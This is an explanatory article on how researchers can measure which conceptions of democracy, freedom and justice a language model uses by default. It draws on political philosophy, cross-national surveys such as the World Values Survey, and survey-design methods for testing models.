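# How to measure whose meaning of democracy, freedom and justice a language model uses

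## Why the same political word carries rival meanings

Almost every modern political movement claims the words democracy, freedom and justice as praise for itself, but different movements apply them to different things. A large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict and write more text, has to use these words in some sense when asked to explain an election, summarise a constitution or help with an essay on civil rights. Measuring whose sense it has picked up requires a scale, which here is a list of the meanings people have given the words.

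Two political scientists could agree on every fact about a state and still disagree about whether it is a democracy. For example, a state might have only one legal party and no way for citizens to vote out the national government, but give nearly everyone schooling, medical care and a pension. Its officials might consult residents before they fix local budgets, and people born poor might often reach high office. One political scientist says this state is not a democracy because citizens cannot remove their rulers. The other says it is, or mostly is, because the government serves the many and draws its officials from every class. More data about the state would not settle the disagreement, because they apply different standards for what counts as a democracy.

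### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

Discussion of such disagreements usually starts with *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a lecture by the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956). It begins with two disputes about a picture. People can settle whether the painter used oils or tempera, because both sides mean the same thing by "oils". Whether the picture is a work of art is harder to settle, because the two sides may have different standards for calling something a work of art. Gallie held that the dispute over the standard never ends for some concepts, whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". Such disputes are still genuine, and each side has respectable arguments.

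Gallie explained how this could be so with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points, no referees and no end of season. The champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for height or swerve or spin, though nobody can bowl with speed alone. Every group of supporters calls its own team the champions and tries to win over the waverers. From this game Gallie drew seven conditions:

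1. The word appraises. To apply it is to credit something with value.
2. The thing it credits has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
4. The achievement is open: changing circumstances alter what counts as an instance, in ways nobody can lay down in advance.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their criteria.
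6. All parties trace their use to an exemplar, an original model whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Democracy fits most of these conditions well. Gallie listed three of its parts: the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political leadership, and continuous active participation in political life. Its exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution. Gallie was openly doubtful about the last condition and asked whether the competition over "democracy" might simply feed conflict between nations.

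One passage in Gallie bears directly on the one-party state. He wrote that people in the West commonly treat the power to remove a government as an absolute requirement of democracy, mistaking a truth about how democracy grew up in their own countries for a truth about democracy everywhere. A society that did very well on equal access and participation might respond to popular opinion without competitive parties. The argument shows that the second political scientist is not talking nonsense, but it gives little reason to think that such a government would stay responsive for long. Gallie compared it only with the practice of certain churches.

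Later philosophers, including John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, made the idea easier to use by distinguishing a concept from a conception. The concept is the thin idea that people share even when they disagree about what it requires, such as rule by the people. A conception is one worked-out reading of it, such as competitive elections plus civil rights. Dworkin's example was a father who tells his children to treat others fairly. He has certain cases in mind, but he wants his children to be guided by fairness itself, and he will admit that one of his own examples was wrong if they persuade him. If he had told them to follow Bentham's utilitarianism in every hard case, he would have given them a conception. A company that instructs a model to "be fair" or "support democratic values" gives it only a concept, as the father did, and the model has to supply the conception.

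### When the dispute is only confusion

Some disputes over words end as soon as the speakers notice that they mean different things. Gallie anticipated the objection that his teams might be playing different games, one competing at fast bowling and another at straight bowling, with the phrase "the champions" hiding the difference. He included the exemplar and the benefit of competition in his list to answer this objection, because people who are all trying to carry on the same tradition have something in common to argue about.

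Cappelen (2023), in *The Concept of Democracy*, finds Gallie's account unconvincing and recommends that people stop using "democracy" and "democratic" in most important contexts. Cappelen notes that most utterances of "Norway is a democracy" provoke no dispute. A dispute may last for decades because it is very difficult or because the participants have lost interest, and neither shows that it is unresolvable. Cappelen also objects that Gallie does nothing to rule out the possibility that the parties are talking past each other. This is a little unfair, since Gallie raised the problem and proposed an answer, but the answer is weak for democracy in particular. An exemplar as loose as "a long tradition of revolts against inequality" would include many movements with little else in common.

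Cappelen borrows a test from the philosopher David Chalmers, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether any disagreement is left. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may find that, without the word "planet", they agree on everything else. The same test can be applied to the argument about the one-party state by forbidding the word "democracy". If both political scientists turn out to think that the state ought to legalise opposition parties, they were only using the word differently. If one thinks that citizens are owed a way to dismiss their rulers and the other thinks that good service and consultation are enough, they really disagree about how people should be governed. Many actual disputes are probably a mixture of the two. The test works as well on a model's answers as on a person's.

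Two further works locate the source of the dispute outside the concept. *What Do We Mean by Democracy?* accepts that the dispute looks endless but attributes it to political practice. *Essential Contestants, Essential Contests* (2017) argues that Gallie's account of the concepts themselves is inadequate and proposes studying the contestants, above all social movements. If they are right, a list of conceptions drawn only from philosophy will miss some, so the list also has to include what governments and movements have claimed in their own documents.

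Not every odd use of a contested word expresses a rival conception. A contested word is a value word that rival traditions all claim but whose proper use they dispute. A government that stuffs ballot boxes and then announces a free vote is lying by the standard it invoked. A government that defines democracy as meeting the people's needs also fails by its own standard if it lets them go hungry. A conception sets a standard that critics can hold its users to, whereas a word is only a slogan if nothing its users do could count as failing.

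### Democracy

The most detailed inventory of conceptions comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects ratings from thousands of country experts. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, cite Gallie and start from the admission that scholars agree on little beyond "rule by the people". They then measure five conceptions:

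- Electoral democracy makes rulers responsive to citizens through periodic elections, backed by wide suffrage and freedom of association and expression.
- Liberal democracy adds protection for individuals and minorities, against the state and against majorities, through civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the executive.
- Participatory democracy asks citizens to take an active part beyond voting, for instance in civil society organisations and referendums.
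- Deliberative democracy requires that decisions come out of respectful, reasoned argument about the public good, and not out of coercion or appeals to emotion.
- Egalitarian democracy holds that gross inequalities of health, education or income stop people from using the political rights they have on paper.

The project also lists majoritarian and consensual democracy, but the researchers could not find a defensible way to measure them in full.

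How democratic a country appears depends on which conception of democracy is measured. In the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States fell during 2025 from 0.84 to 0.74 on the electoral index, which runs from 0 to 1, and from 0.75 to 0.57 on the liberal one. The liberal score fell further partly as an artefact of experts re-scoring the quality of elections only in election years, and partly because a legislature that stops checking the president directly lowers that score. The news outlet Madhyamam reported from the same data that India ranks 83rd out of 179 countries on the participatory component, 106th on the electoral index and 138th on the egalitarian component.

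V-Dem's scale is not neutral between all seven principles, and its makers are frank about that. They would not call a regime without elections democratic "in any sense", and they build the electoral score into every other index. With P for a country's electoral score and C for its score on, say, the egalitarian component, the index is

0.25 × P^1.585 + 0.25 × C + 0.5 × P^1.585 × C

The odd exponent makes a country with P at 0.5 and a perfect C score exactly 0.5. If the one-party state has an electoral score of zero, the first and last terms are zero, so it scores at most 0.25, even if it treats its citizens with perfect equality. The first political scientist would find that limit about right, or even generous.

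The Chinese government's white paper *China: Democracy That Works* (State Council Information Office, 2021) objects that measuring all political systems "against a single yardstick" is itself undemocratic. It sets out an official doctrine called whole-process people's democracy, under the leadership of the Communist Party. According to the Henan government's summary (2021), the doctrine combines procedural with substantive democracy, and concern for process with concern for results. Its essence is the people's status as masters of the country, which the white paper says is reflected in the Party's policies and in efforts to meet people's expectations of a better life. Under this doctrine, welfare provision therefore counts as evidence of democracy, whereas an electoral democrat would call it good government.

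This use of the word meets Gallie's fifth condition, because it is made in full knowledge of the rival use and directed against it. Electoral democrats answer that without competitive elections, rulers judge their own performance, and citizens who disagree with that judgment have no safe way to act on it. Defenders of the doctrine reply that a vote every few years leaves citizens idle between elections. The main disagreement is over whether results and consultation can make a government answerable to its people when nobody can dismiss it.

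### Freedom

Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* drew the best-known distinction between conceptions of freedom. Negative liberty is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, so that one's life depends on one's own decisions. Berlin thought both were real values but feared that a government claiming to know a person's true self could use the idea of positive liberty to coerce that person and call the result freedom.

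In 1967 the American philosopher Gerald MacCallum denied that there were two concepts of freedom. He argued that every claim about freedom has the form "X is free from Y to do (or become) Z", where X is the agent, Y the obstacle and Z the action or condition. On this view, people who seem to hold different concepts fill in X, Y and Z differently. For example, some count poverty as an obstacle and others do not. In the vocabulary above, the formula is the concept and the ways of filling it in are conceptions. Berlin objected that a man struggling against his chains may have no further goal in mind, which would leave Z empty.

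Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) revived a third conception, freedom as non-domination. A person is free when nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, whether or not anyone uses that power. Suppose a censor may cut a journalist's work for any reason but has never cut a word. On a simple negative reading, she is free to publish, since nobody has stopped her. Pettit would call her unfree, because the censor could cut her work at any time. In MacCallum's formula, both readings have the same X (the journalist) and Z (publishing), but they disagree over whether Y (the constraint) covers only actual cuts or also the power to make them. A defender of positive liberty would ask whether she has any share in making the law that gives the censor his job.

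### Justice

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, lists many things thinkers have taken justice to be, from social harmony to freedom from domination, and argues that these are different answers to the question of what people owe one another, rather than new labels for the same one. An invented case illustrates the main ones. A society with three groups of equal size must choose between two economic arrangements. The first gives each group prospects worth 20. The second gives the groups prospects worth 15, 40 and 50.

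A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, picks the second arrangement, 105 against 60. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, race, talents or religion. He argued that they would first insist on equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would then allow only those inequalities that benefit the worst off. If liberties and opportunities are equal in both arrangements, these principles favour the first, where the worst off get 20 instead of 15. The veil alone does not produce this result. As Neuman notes, the economist John Harsanyi had already shown that someone who has an equal chance of becoming anybody, and who maximises expected welfare, chooses as a utilitarian would.

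Robert Nozick would have refused to choose from these figures alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a distribution is just if people acquired their holdings justly and passed them on by voluntary exchange or gift, with redress for past wrongs, so he would need to know how the holdings came about. Someone who thinks justice means giving people what they deserve would ask who contributed what. Gallie treated this view as one of only two popular conceptions of social justice. In the first, which he labelled liberal, the meritorious individual receives what is due. In the second, which he labelled socialist, people co-operate and share the product so that all who take part can live decently. He remarked that any serious morality contains both.

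The Confucian tradition starts from roles and relationships. In the *Analects*, a governor praises a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his country, upright fathers and sons cover for each other. The same book advises rulers to worry less about having little than about uneven shares. Zhu Xi, the twelfth-century commentator whose reading became standard for centuries, explained "even" as each person receiving the portion proper to them. On that reading, the advice is compatible with a steep hierarchy and doesn't necessarily support the first arrangement, although it sounds as if it does. None of the Chinese terms in these passages exactly matches the English word "justice", and Confucian thinkers disagree about what the terms require.

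### How a model comes to use a word one way

A language model can use "justice" fluently without anyone having given it a definition. In pretraining, the first stage of its development, the model is given a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next one gets a higher probability in future. After trillions of such steps, the model has learned which words tend to appear together. In English-language journalism, "democracy" often appears near mentions of ballots, courts and newspapers, while in Chinese party documents *minzhu*, the usual translation, appears near "masters of the country". A model trained on both could learn more than one conception of democracy.

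Neuman gives several reasons why the outcome does not reflect everyone who has used the word equally. Literate and well-connected people produce more of the text, English has a privileged place in many collections, and developers filter what goes in. A minority view with a coherent and influential literature may also affect the outcome more than a common opinion that few people argue for well. These are arguments about what should happen, and experiments are needed to measure how much each factor matters.

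In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, train it on people's ratings of its answers, or have it criticise its own drafts against written principles, some of which take their values from law. Each method can push the model towards one meaning of a word without mentioning the word. Raters who prefer calm, inclusive answers may teach a model to write about justice in the language of rights and balance, whatever the training text contained. Neuman lists four possible sources of an impartial-sounding answer: real reasoning from principle, an average of the views in the training text, the habits of the educated institutions that wrote much of that text, and the preferences that post-training rewards. The prose can look the same in all four cases. To tell them apart, Neuman calls for comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the same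 model after post-training.

The last influence is the prompt. A user may ask for a verdict "in Rawls's sense", give the model a character to play, or write in Arabic about a country where few people speak it. The prompt language, the country in question and the country where developers built the model are separate factors, any of which might affect how the model reads a political word. When the prompt doesn't specify a sense, the conception the model applies is its default reading.

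### Meaning, approval and praise

A default reading is easy to confuse with endorsement and favourability. Endorsement is how strongly a respondent approves of something under a given word. Favourability is how positively an answer portrays a particular government, leader or institution. Suppose a researcher asks two invented models, A and B, three questions about the one-party state.

| Question | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
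|---|---|---|---|
| Is this state a democracy, and why? | Default reading | No: citizens cannot remove the government | Yes: the government meets people's needs and consults them |
| How important is it to live in a democracy, from 1 to 10? | Endorsement | 10 | 10 |
| Describe the government in a paragraph. | Favourability | Warm, mostly about clinics and schools | Cold, mostly about corruption |

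Model A describes the government favorably but doesn't call it democratic, while Model B calls it democratic but describes it unfavorably. Both endorse democracy to the same degree, but they mean different things by it. A third model could share A's reading of the word and answer 4 to the second question because it rates stability above elections. Cappelen makes the same point about people. If citizens mean a hundred different things by "democracy", nobody can sum up their views by reporting that they all think democracy is good. Survey answers range from elections to lower crime, which suggests that this is a practical problem.

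The three are harder to keep apart in real answers than in a table, because "democracy" is a term of praise and denying that a state is one sounds like an attack. A model with a purely electoral conception, trained to avoid giving offence, might therefore call the one-party state "a different form of democracy". A researcher who had only that sentence could attribute to the model a conception it applies nowhere else.

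## Setting the human benchmark

To show that a model uses an American or a Chinese sense of "democracy", researchers need to know what Americans and Chinese people mean by the word. Philosophers and governments supply possible conceptions, but not how many people hold each one. Some researchers infer a nation's usage from word patterns in its newspapers and books, but these mostly reflect the people who write them. Surveys also reach people who never publish anything, and surveys about democracy now cover most of the world.

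### Nine features of democracy

The most widely used questions come from the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has interviewed people about their values since 1981. Interviewers first tell respondents that many things are desirable without being essential to democracy. They then read out nine features and ask how essential each one is, from 1 ("not at all an essential characteristic of democracy") to 10. Researchers usually sort the features into three groups:

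- Liberal: people choose their leaders in free elections; civil rights protect people from state oppression; women have the same rights as men.
- Social: governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor; people receive state aid for unemployment; the state makes people's incomes equal.
- Authoritarian: the army takes over when government is incompetent; religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws; people obey their rulers.

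Respondents also answer separate questions about how important it is to them to live in a democracy and how democratic their country is today. The importance question measures endorsement of democracy, while the nine features are meant to capture what respondents mean by it.

Suppose Ana and Ben both rate living in a democracy at 10 out of 10. Ana averages 9 on the liberal items and 2 on the authoritarian ones, while Ben averages 8 and 5. Subtracting the authoritarian average from the liberal one gives Ana 7 and Ben 3. They endorse democracy equally and both want free elections, but Ben's idea of democracy gives a much larger role to generals, clerics or obedience.

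Subtraction also loses information. Carla, another invented respondent, averages 4 on the liberal items and 1 on the authoritarian ones, so she scores 3 as well. She rejects army rule, but she also doesn't think elections matter much to democracy. A researcher who had only the final scores would group her with Ben.

Christian Welzel, who designed the battery, once placed liberal and authoritarian answers on a single scale of this kind. In *Democracy Misunderstood*, Welzel and Kirsch (2017) abandoned that scale after a factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers rise and fall together. Across the whole sample, the correlation between the liberal and authoritarian readings was only 0.05, which is close to no relationship. If the readings were opposites, people who rated one set high would have rated the other low.

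In the same analysis, the three social items did not form a dimension of their own and were only weakly and inconsistently related to the other two groups, so Welzel and Kirsch dropped them. "Social" is therefore a label that researchers put on three questions, with little sign that respondents hold it as one coherent view. This matters for the imaginary one-party state with good clinics and no opposition, because the social items are the part of the battery closest to the case for calling it democratic.

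A low rating is ambiguous too. Someone who thinks army rule would destroy democracy and someone who thinks it has nothing to do with democracy can both answer 1. In the seventh wave, interviewers could record a 0 for "against democracy", but only if the respondent volunteered that answer. A model's low rating on the same ten-point scale is ambiguous in the same way, and a follow-up question would help with both people and models.

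### Liberal and authoritarian at once

Welzel and Kirsch used the sixth wave, from 2010 to 2014, with about 75,000 respondents in 60 countries. They rescaled the ratings, which ran from 1 to 10, to run from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Average, 0 to 1 | Rated it 8 or higher | Rated it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free elections | 0.77 | 67% | 3% |
| Women's equal rights | 0.76 | 65% | 4% |
| Civil rights against the state | 0.71 | 56% | 4% |
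| Obeying rulers | 0.56 | 37% | 12% |
| Army takeover | 0.38 | 21% | 28% |
| Religious authorities interpreting laws | 0.36 | 18% | 28% |

Almost everybody thinks free elections are part of democracy, so researchers learn very little from a model's agreement. People differ much more on the three authoritarian items, where national averages ran from 0.16 in Germany and Sweden to about 0.85 in Egypt and Pakistan. Ben's average of 5 becomes 0.44 on this scale, close to the average of 0.46 for all respondents, while Ana's average of 2 becomes 0.11, below even the German and Swedish averages.

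People like Ben are common. More than 15,000 respondents, over a fifth of the sample, scored above 0.60 on both the liberal and the authoritarian items. In Japan, people who rated the liberal items high tended to rate the authoritarian items low (correlation −0.41). In India, people who rated the liberal items high tended to rate the authoritarian items high too (correlation +0.45).

Part of this may come from respondents who give a high number to whatever the interviewer reads out. That habit can't explain everything, since average ratings for army takeover are about half those for free elections. But it could explain a good share of the people who score high on both sets, and researchers can't easily use the battery to distinguish them from people with a considered view that strong authority and free elections belong together.

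The authoritarian index also has a weakness. Its three items correlate at only 0.27 to 0.39, so a person who wants clerics to interpret the law may not support military rule. Welzel and Kirsch argue that averaging the items is justified because each covers a different kind of unchecked power and the index predicts related attitudes better than any single item. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain authoritarianism. For describing a model's conception of democracy, it is safer to keep the items separate, because a theocratic conception and a military one could produce the same average.

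In many countries that aren't democracies, large majorities say they want democracy. Welzel and Kirsch found that where authoritarian readings of democracy are common, people also rate their own country as more democratic than outside measures do, with a correlation of 0.72 between countries. Among individuals, authoritarian readings were only weakly correlated (0.14) with openly preferring authoritarian rule. Asking people, or a model, whether they support democracy would therefore miss most of the difference in what they mean by it.

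Welzel and Kirsch call these readings misunderstandings because they take the liberal tradition as the correct account of the word. The abstract of the journal version, *Democracy Misunderstood* (2018), uses a milder term, describing popular understandings as "ambiguous". A researcher can use the ratings without accepting either description, because if many Egyptians think religious interpretation of the law is essential to democracy, that is evidence of how Egyptians use the word.

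It is harder to tell whether the answers are sincere. Authoritarian readings are more common in repressive states, with a correlation of 0.57, so some respondents may have hidden their real views out of caution. Welzel and Kirsch argue against this explanation because repression no longer predicts the readings once they account for education, access to information and values that favour personal choice. They also argue that people in repressive countries don't refuse to answer more often. This second argument is weak, since a frightened person may find it safer to agree than to stay silent. Interviewers in the seventh wave noted whether anyone else could follow the conversation, which would allow a more direct check.

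### Guardians in China

None of the nine features describes wise leaders who consult the public and look after its interests. "People obey their rulers" covers the public's duty in such an arrangement but not the leaders' duties. The battery could therefore miss a meaning of democracy close to the one in the Chinese government's white paper.

Lu and Shi (2014), in *The battle of ideas and discourses before democratic transition*, wrote new survey questions to capture how people understand democracy. They began by comparing public opinion in 30 African and Asian societies with the ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. If people everywhere shared a liberal understanding of democracy, residents of less free places should have been much more likely to say that their country was not a democracy. The relationship was weak,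 and mainland China, Vietnam, Thailand and Singapore were extreme outliers.

Earlier surveys had mostly sorted people's definitions into liberal ones and everything else. Lu and Shi objected that the leftover category mixes very different views. Someone who says that economic growth is the most important feature of democracy might mean that a democracy needs growth as well as elections, or that any government that delivers growth is a democracy. An authoritarian leader would welcome the second view but might feel threatened by the first.

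Lu and Shi contrast the liberal reading with what they call the guardianship discourse, which they trace to Plato and Confucius and later to Lenin. On this view, a country is democratic when capable and virtuous leaders, with wide freedom to decide, listen to the people and sincerely pursue their interests. Both readings promise stability and benefits for the whole society, but they differ on how the government should be run, so Lu and Shi focused their questions on that difference.

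In a national survey of mainland China, Lu and Shi found that a majority understood democracy in the guardianship sense. This understanding led people to see the Chinese government as more or less democratic. Lu and Shi attribute its spread to state control of schools and media, which they call indoctrination, helped by older Confucian and Leninist traditions. A survey can link this understanding to schooling and media use, but it cannot easily separate what the state taught people from what they would have believed anyway. Lu and Shi chose China because their theory was most likely to hold there, so the result is weak evidence of how common the understanding is elsewhere.

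### Making people choose

Regional surveys address some of the battery's problems with different questions. The European Social Survey ran a module on democracy in 29 countries in 2012. Interviewers asked how important a feature was for democracy in general, on a scale from 0 to 10, and then how far it applied in the respondent's own country. Asking both makes it easier to separate someone's standard for democracy from their opinion of the government. For example, a respondent can say that fair courts are vital to democracy and that the courts in their own country are unfair.

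The Asian Barometer, which covers East and Southeast Asia, has asked respondents to pick the single most essential feature of democracy from a short list, so they can't endorse every option. Afrobarometer (2015) has data from 34 countries on a similar question, whose options include free and fair elections and a government that narrows the gap between rich and poor. Jie Lu and Yun-han Chu studied answers to such questions and found that many people, especially in developing countries, put concrete benefits ahead of elections or the protection of rights.

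A forced-choice question makes someone who thinks that elections and equality are both indispensable drop one, and the answer then looks like that of a person who never cared about it. Forced choices therefore exaggerate disagreement, whereas ratings exaggerate agreement, so a result that appears in both formats is more trustworthy. For the same reason, researchers should compare a model's answers with human answers given in the same format.

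### The mother of twins

All these surveys depend on the assumption that a translated word means roughly the same thing in each language. The political scientist Frederic Schaffer doubted this after fieldwork in Senegal, where elections date back to the middle of the nineteenth century. He interviewed people in Wolof about *demokaraasi*, a word borrowed from the French *démocratie*. As he told Garškaitė (2020), in *Democracy (and Science) in Translation*, people used it for elections and competition between parties. Several also compared it to a mother of twins, who, according to a proverb, should lie on her back so that neither infant gets more chances to nurse.

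Applied to politics, the proverb means that a government should treat people evenly. If it does, it matters little how it reached its decision or whether it followed the law. This standard differs from both the liberal one and the social items in the World Values Survey. Taxing the rich to help the poor, for example, seems to treat the twins differently. A Wolof speaker could rate free elections at 10 with the proverb in mind, and an analyst would not know it.

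Schaffer (1998), in *Democracy in Translation*, argues that such meanings change what people are doing when they vote. In his account, Wolof voters choose a candidate partly to strengthen their community's solidarity, and not necessarily to hold an official to account. He compares foreign experts to people who watch checkers and complain about the standard of chess.

In later work in the Philippines, Schaffer criticized surveys directly. When asked about *demokrasya*, the rough Tagalog equivalent of "democracy", Filipinos often mentioned *kalayaan*, roughly "freedom". Reports on the Asian Barometer tended to count that answer as a reference to civil liberties. Schaffer thought this was wrong, and the more of the original data he read, the less he trusted it. He concluded that surveys are a poor tool for finding out what a word means locally and that long interviews about ordinary usage are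 much better.

Russell Dalton, Doh Chull Shin and Willy Jou had already collected answers from dozens of countries to open questions, in which people define democracy in their own words. Freedom and civil liberties came up most often, even in places with little experience of democracy. Using open questions addresses the complaint that fixed lists suggest answers to people, but not the complaint about *kalayaan*, because somebody still has to decide which English category each answer belongs in.

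A better argument for surveys is that a few dozen interviews can reveal the mother-of-twins reading but can't show whether one Wolof speaker in ten holds it or nine in ten. Schaffer's interviews about *demokrasya* came from one small place, so he turned to the Asian Barometer to learn about the rest of the country. It is probably best to find the readings through interviews, then use a survey written around what people said to count how many hold each one. Lu and Shi did something like this second step for guardianship. Researchers who test models in several languages need similar checks on their own translations.

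### Freedom and justice

There is much less data on what people mean by freedom and justice. The World Values Survey has no list of features that might be essential to freedom, but it does make people choose between freedom and equality, and between freedom and security. Their choices show which value they put first, but someone who picks freedom could mean a press without censors or enough money to leave a bad job. The choices are therefore closer to a measure of endorsement than of meaning.

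Survey measures of justice are slightly better. In 2018 the European Social Survey included a module on fairness, with four statements about when a society is fair: when income and wealth are equally distributed, when hard-working people earn more than others, when the poor are cared for regardless of what they give back, and when people from high-status families enjoy privileges. These statements distinguish equality, desert, need and inherited rank, so they are more informative than a single question about whether justice is good.

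None of the four statements captures Rawls's conception or Nozick's. The data come from Europe, and "fair" and "just" differ slightly in meaning even in English. For other regions, researchers often depend on fieldwork such as James Scott's *The Moral Economy of the Peasant*. Scott studied villagers in Southeast Asia who judged a landlord's claims largely by whether the claims left a family enough to live on. Schaffer says the book alerted him to how far ideas of justice can differ from those familiar to an American.

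For these two words, a researcher will usually have to collect a new benchmark. One way is to put the same short cases, such as the journalist whose censor has never cut a word, to people in several countries and then to the model. This costs more than downloading a dataset. Until someone has done it, researchers should be more cautious in their conclusions about how a model interprets "freedom".

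### Choosing whose answers count

Even with good data, the conclusion about a model depends on which people the researcher compares it with. For example, a hypothetical model that always rates the item "People obey their rulers" 7 would exactly match the median of the 3,036 responses that the World Values Survey (2023) recorded in its 2018 survey of China.

An answer of 7 is close to both the unweighted Chinese average, which is about 6.4 on the original scale, and the average for all 60 countries in the previous wave, which was about 6.0. The match can't show that the model has a Chinese reading, because the item barely separates China from everywhere else. To support that claim, a researcher needs items on which the candidate countries differ, and needs to report how well the model matches the other countries.

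Using the full spread of Chinese answers changes the result again. Only 9.5% of respondents chose 7, while about 20% chose 10 and about 10% chose 1. A model that always answers 7 matches the middle of the Chinese answers but misses one of the country's sharpest disagreements. It would do better by this measure if its answers varied as people's do, or if it described Chinese opinion as divided when asked.

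Political attitudes usually vary more within countries than between them. Welzel and Kirsch found that three quarters of the variation in authoritarian readings of democracy lies within countries. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries and put the share at 70% for what they call democratic commitment, after removing measurement error. Their measure mixes authoritarian values with satisfaction with how democracy is working, so it doesn't measure what people mean by the word, but the result is consistent with Welzel and Kirsch's. They also found that a country's average is a poor predictor of how divided it is.

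A consensus estimate is a compromise between the average and the full spread of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, estimated a consensus answer for each of ten countries by giving more weight to people whose answers resemble everyone else's. They also measured the strength of the consensus, which lets them detect models that agree with one another more than the public does. The weighting makes sense if there is a shared culture to find, but on a contested word it makes minority traditions even less visible, and those are often the ones in dispute.

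Scholars are an attractive alternative because they have thought about the question. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, invited 9,820 political scientists at 511 US institutions in February 2017 to say which qualities are most essential to democracy, and 1,571 replied. Most scholars in the electoral or liberal tradition would presumably rate obedience to rulers far below 7, so the invented model is wrong by their standard. But the survey covers one profession in one country, and its response rate was 16%.

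Scholars' definitions of democracy also change with politics. Schaffer describes Ido Oren's research on how American political scientists have defined democracy over time. At the end of the nineteenth century, many understood it in terms of merit and regarded Germany as a model democracy, a view that became hard to defend during the First World War. In the 1930s, many defined it by equality and fair outcomes. Schaffer says that electoral definitions came from the Cold War, when the US government wanted a definition that clearly excluded the Soviet Union. This dating is slightly too simple, since the economist Joseph Schumpeter published a famous electoral definition in 1942, before the Cold War began. Even so, a language model that defines democracy as today's scholars do is using one period's definition.

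A party or intellectual tradition gives the most precise benchmark, though its views can differ from those of the public it claims to represent. A Chinese Party theorist might give the statement that people obey their "rulers" a 1 on the grounds that the people are the masters, a reason quite unlike a liberal's. An essay on the site Books and Ideas describes a further split among Chinese intellectuals. Liberals deplore the freeze on political reform, while the New Left puts social reform first, and both call for democratisation. No ratings of the nine features have been published for any of these groups, so a researcher would have to work from their texts or interview their members.

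Surveys group people by country, but a user who writes to a model in Arabic could be in Cairo, Baghdad or Paris. The seventh-wave questionnaire asked which language people normally speak at home, so researchers can regroup respondents by language and compare a model's Arabic answers with those of Arabic speakers from several countries. If those speakers' answers differ by country, there is no single human benchmark for the model's answers in Arabic.

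## Asking a model survey questions

Once researchers have chosen a group of people for comparison, the cheapest test is to give a model the same questionnaire the group answered. They can repeat a question hundreds of times and in many wordings, which would tire a human respondent. But a model's answer can depend on details that people would barely notice. Many of the questions researchers have given models also measure support for an idea such as democracy, rather than what the respondent means by it.

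### Choosing the questions

A test of meaning should use the World Values Survey's nine items on what is essential to democracy, not its question about how important it is to live in a democracy. Researchers also have to keep treating the nine items as questions about meaning.

*Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) includes items from the battery, but files "Governments tax the rich and subsidize the poor" under income redistribution and women's equal rights under the role of women. If a model rated both features only 2 for how essential they are to democracy, because a monarchy could also have them, these categories would make its answers look like opposition to redistribution and equal rights, although it had expressed no view on either.

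A test of the meaning a model uses by default should also leave any country or character out of the prompt. A model might imitate Egyptian respondents very well on request and still use a different sense of "democracy" when nobody mentions Egypt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) used 101 survey questions to test whether naming a country moves the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models towards that country's.

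### Wording, order and repetition

The prompt should reproduce the survey's own introduction, state what 1 and 10 mean, and ask for one number. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) gave all five models the same template, which listed the options and ended with "my answer would be". This makes the models comparable, but it can't show whether a different template would have ranked them differently. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) averaged each model's answers over ten prompt wordings. That is better, but an average of 6 could come from a model that answers 9 to half the wordings and 3 to the rest, so researchers should also report the spread.

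Reversing the scale also reveals whether a model tends to produce high numbers regardless of what they mean. Suppose a model answers 8 when 10 means "essential", and also answers 8 when 1 means "essential". The second answer is equivalent to a 3 on the original scale. The two average 5.5, the midpoint, so the first 8 reflected only this tendency.

Repetition matters because models usually choose words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) lists a 2023 study, *Which Humans?*, that drew 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with those of people in 65 nations. In a preliminary draft, *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked each question 300 times. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* has 21,008 responses, which works out to only one for each combination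 of question, country, model and prompt. A single answer of 6 doesn't show whether the model nearly always answers 6 or often gives very different answers.

Researchers also need to count missing answers. Han and Liu put 260 questions to four models, which should have produced 312,000 answers in English, but they report about 280,000. They discarded answers whose written reasoning exceeded a length limit, which may explain the gap. If the missing answers cluster on the most disputed questions, the remaining ones will make a model's answers look more consistent than they are.

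### Comparing all the answers

One common way to compare the full spread of answers is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let P be the share of a model's answers at each point of the scale, Q the share of people's answers, and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The invented model that always rates "People obey their rulers" 7 has a divergence of about 0.77 from the Chinese answers, even though 7 is the median Chinese answer.

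However, the measure ignores the order of the scale. If everyone in a country answered 7, a model that always answered 8 and one that always answered 1 would both score 1. The earth mover's distance is therefore worth adding for ratings. It is the average number of points by which answers would have to shift for the distributions to match, which in this example is 1 for the first model and 6 for the second.

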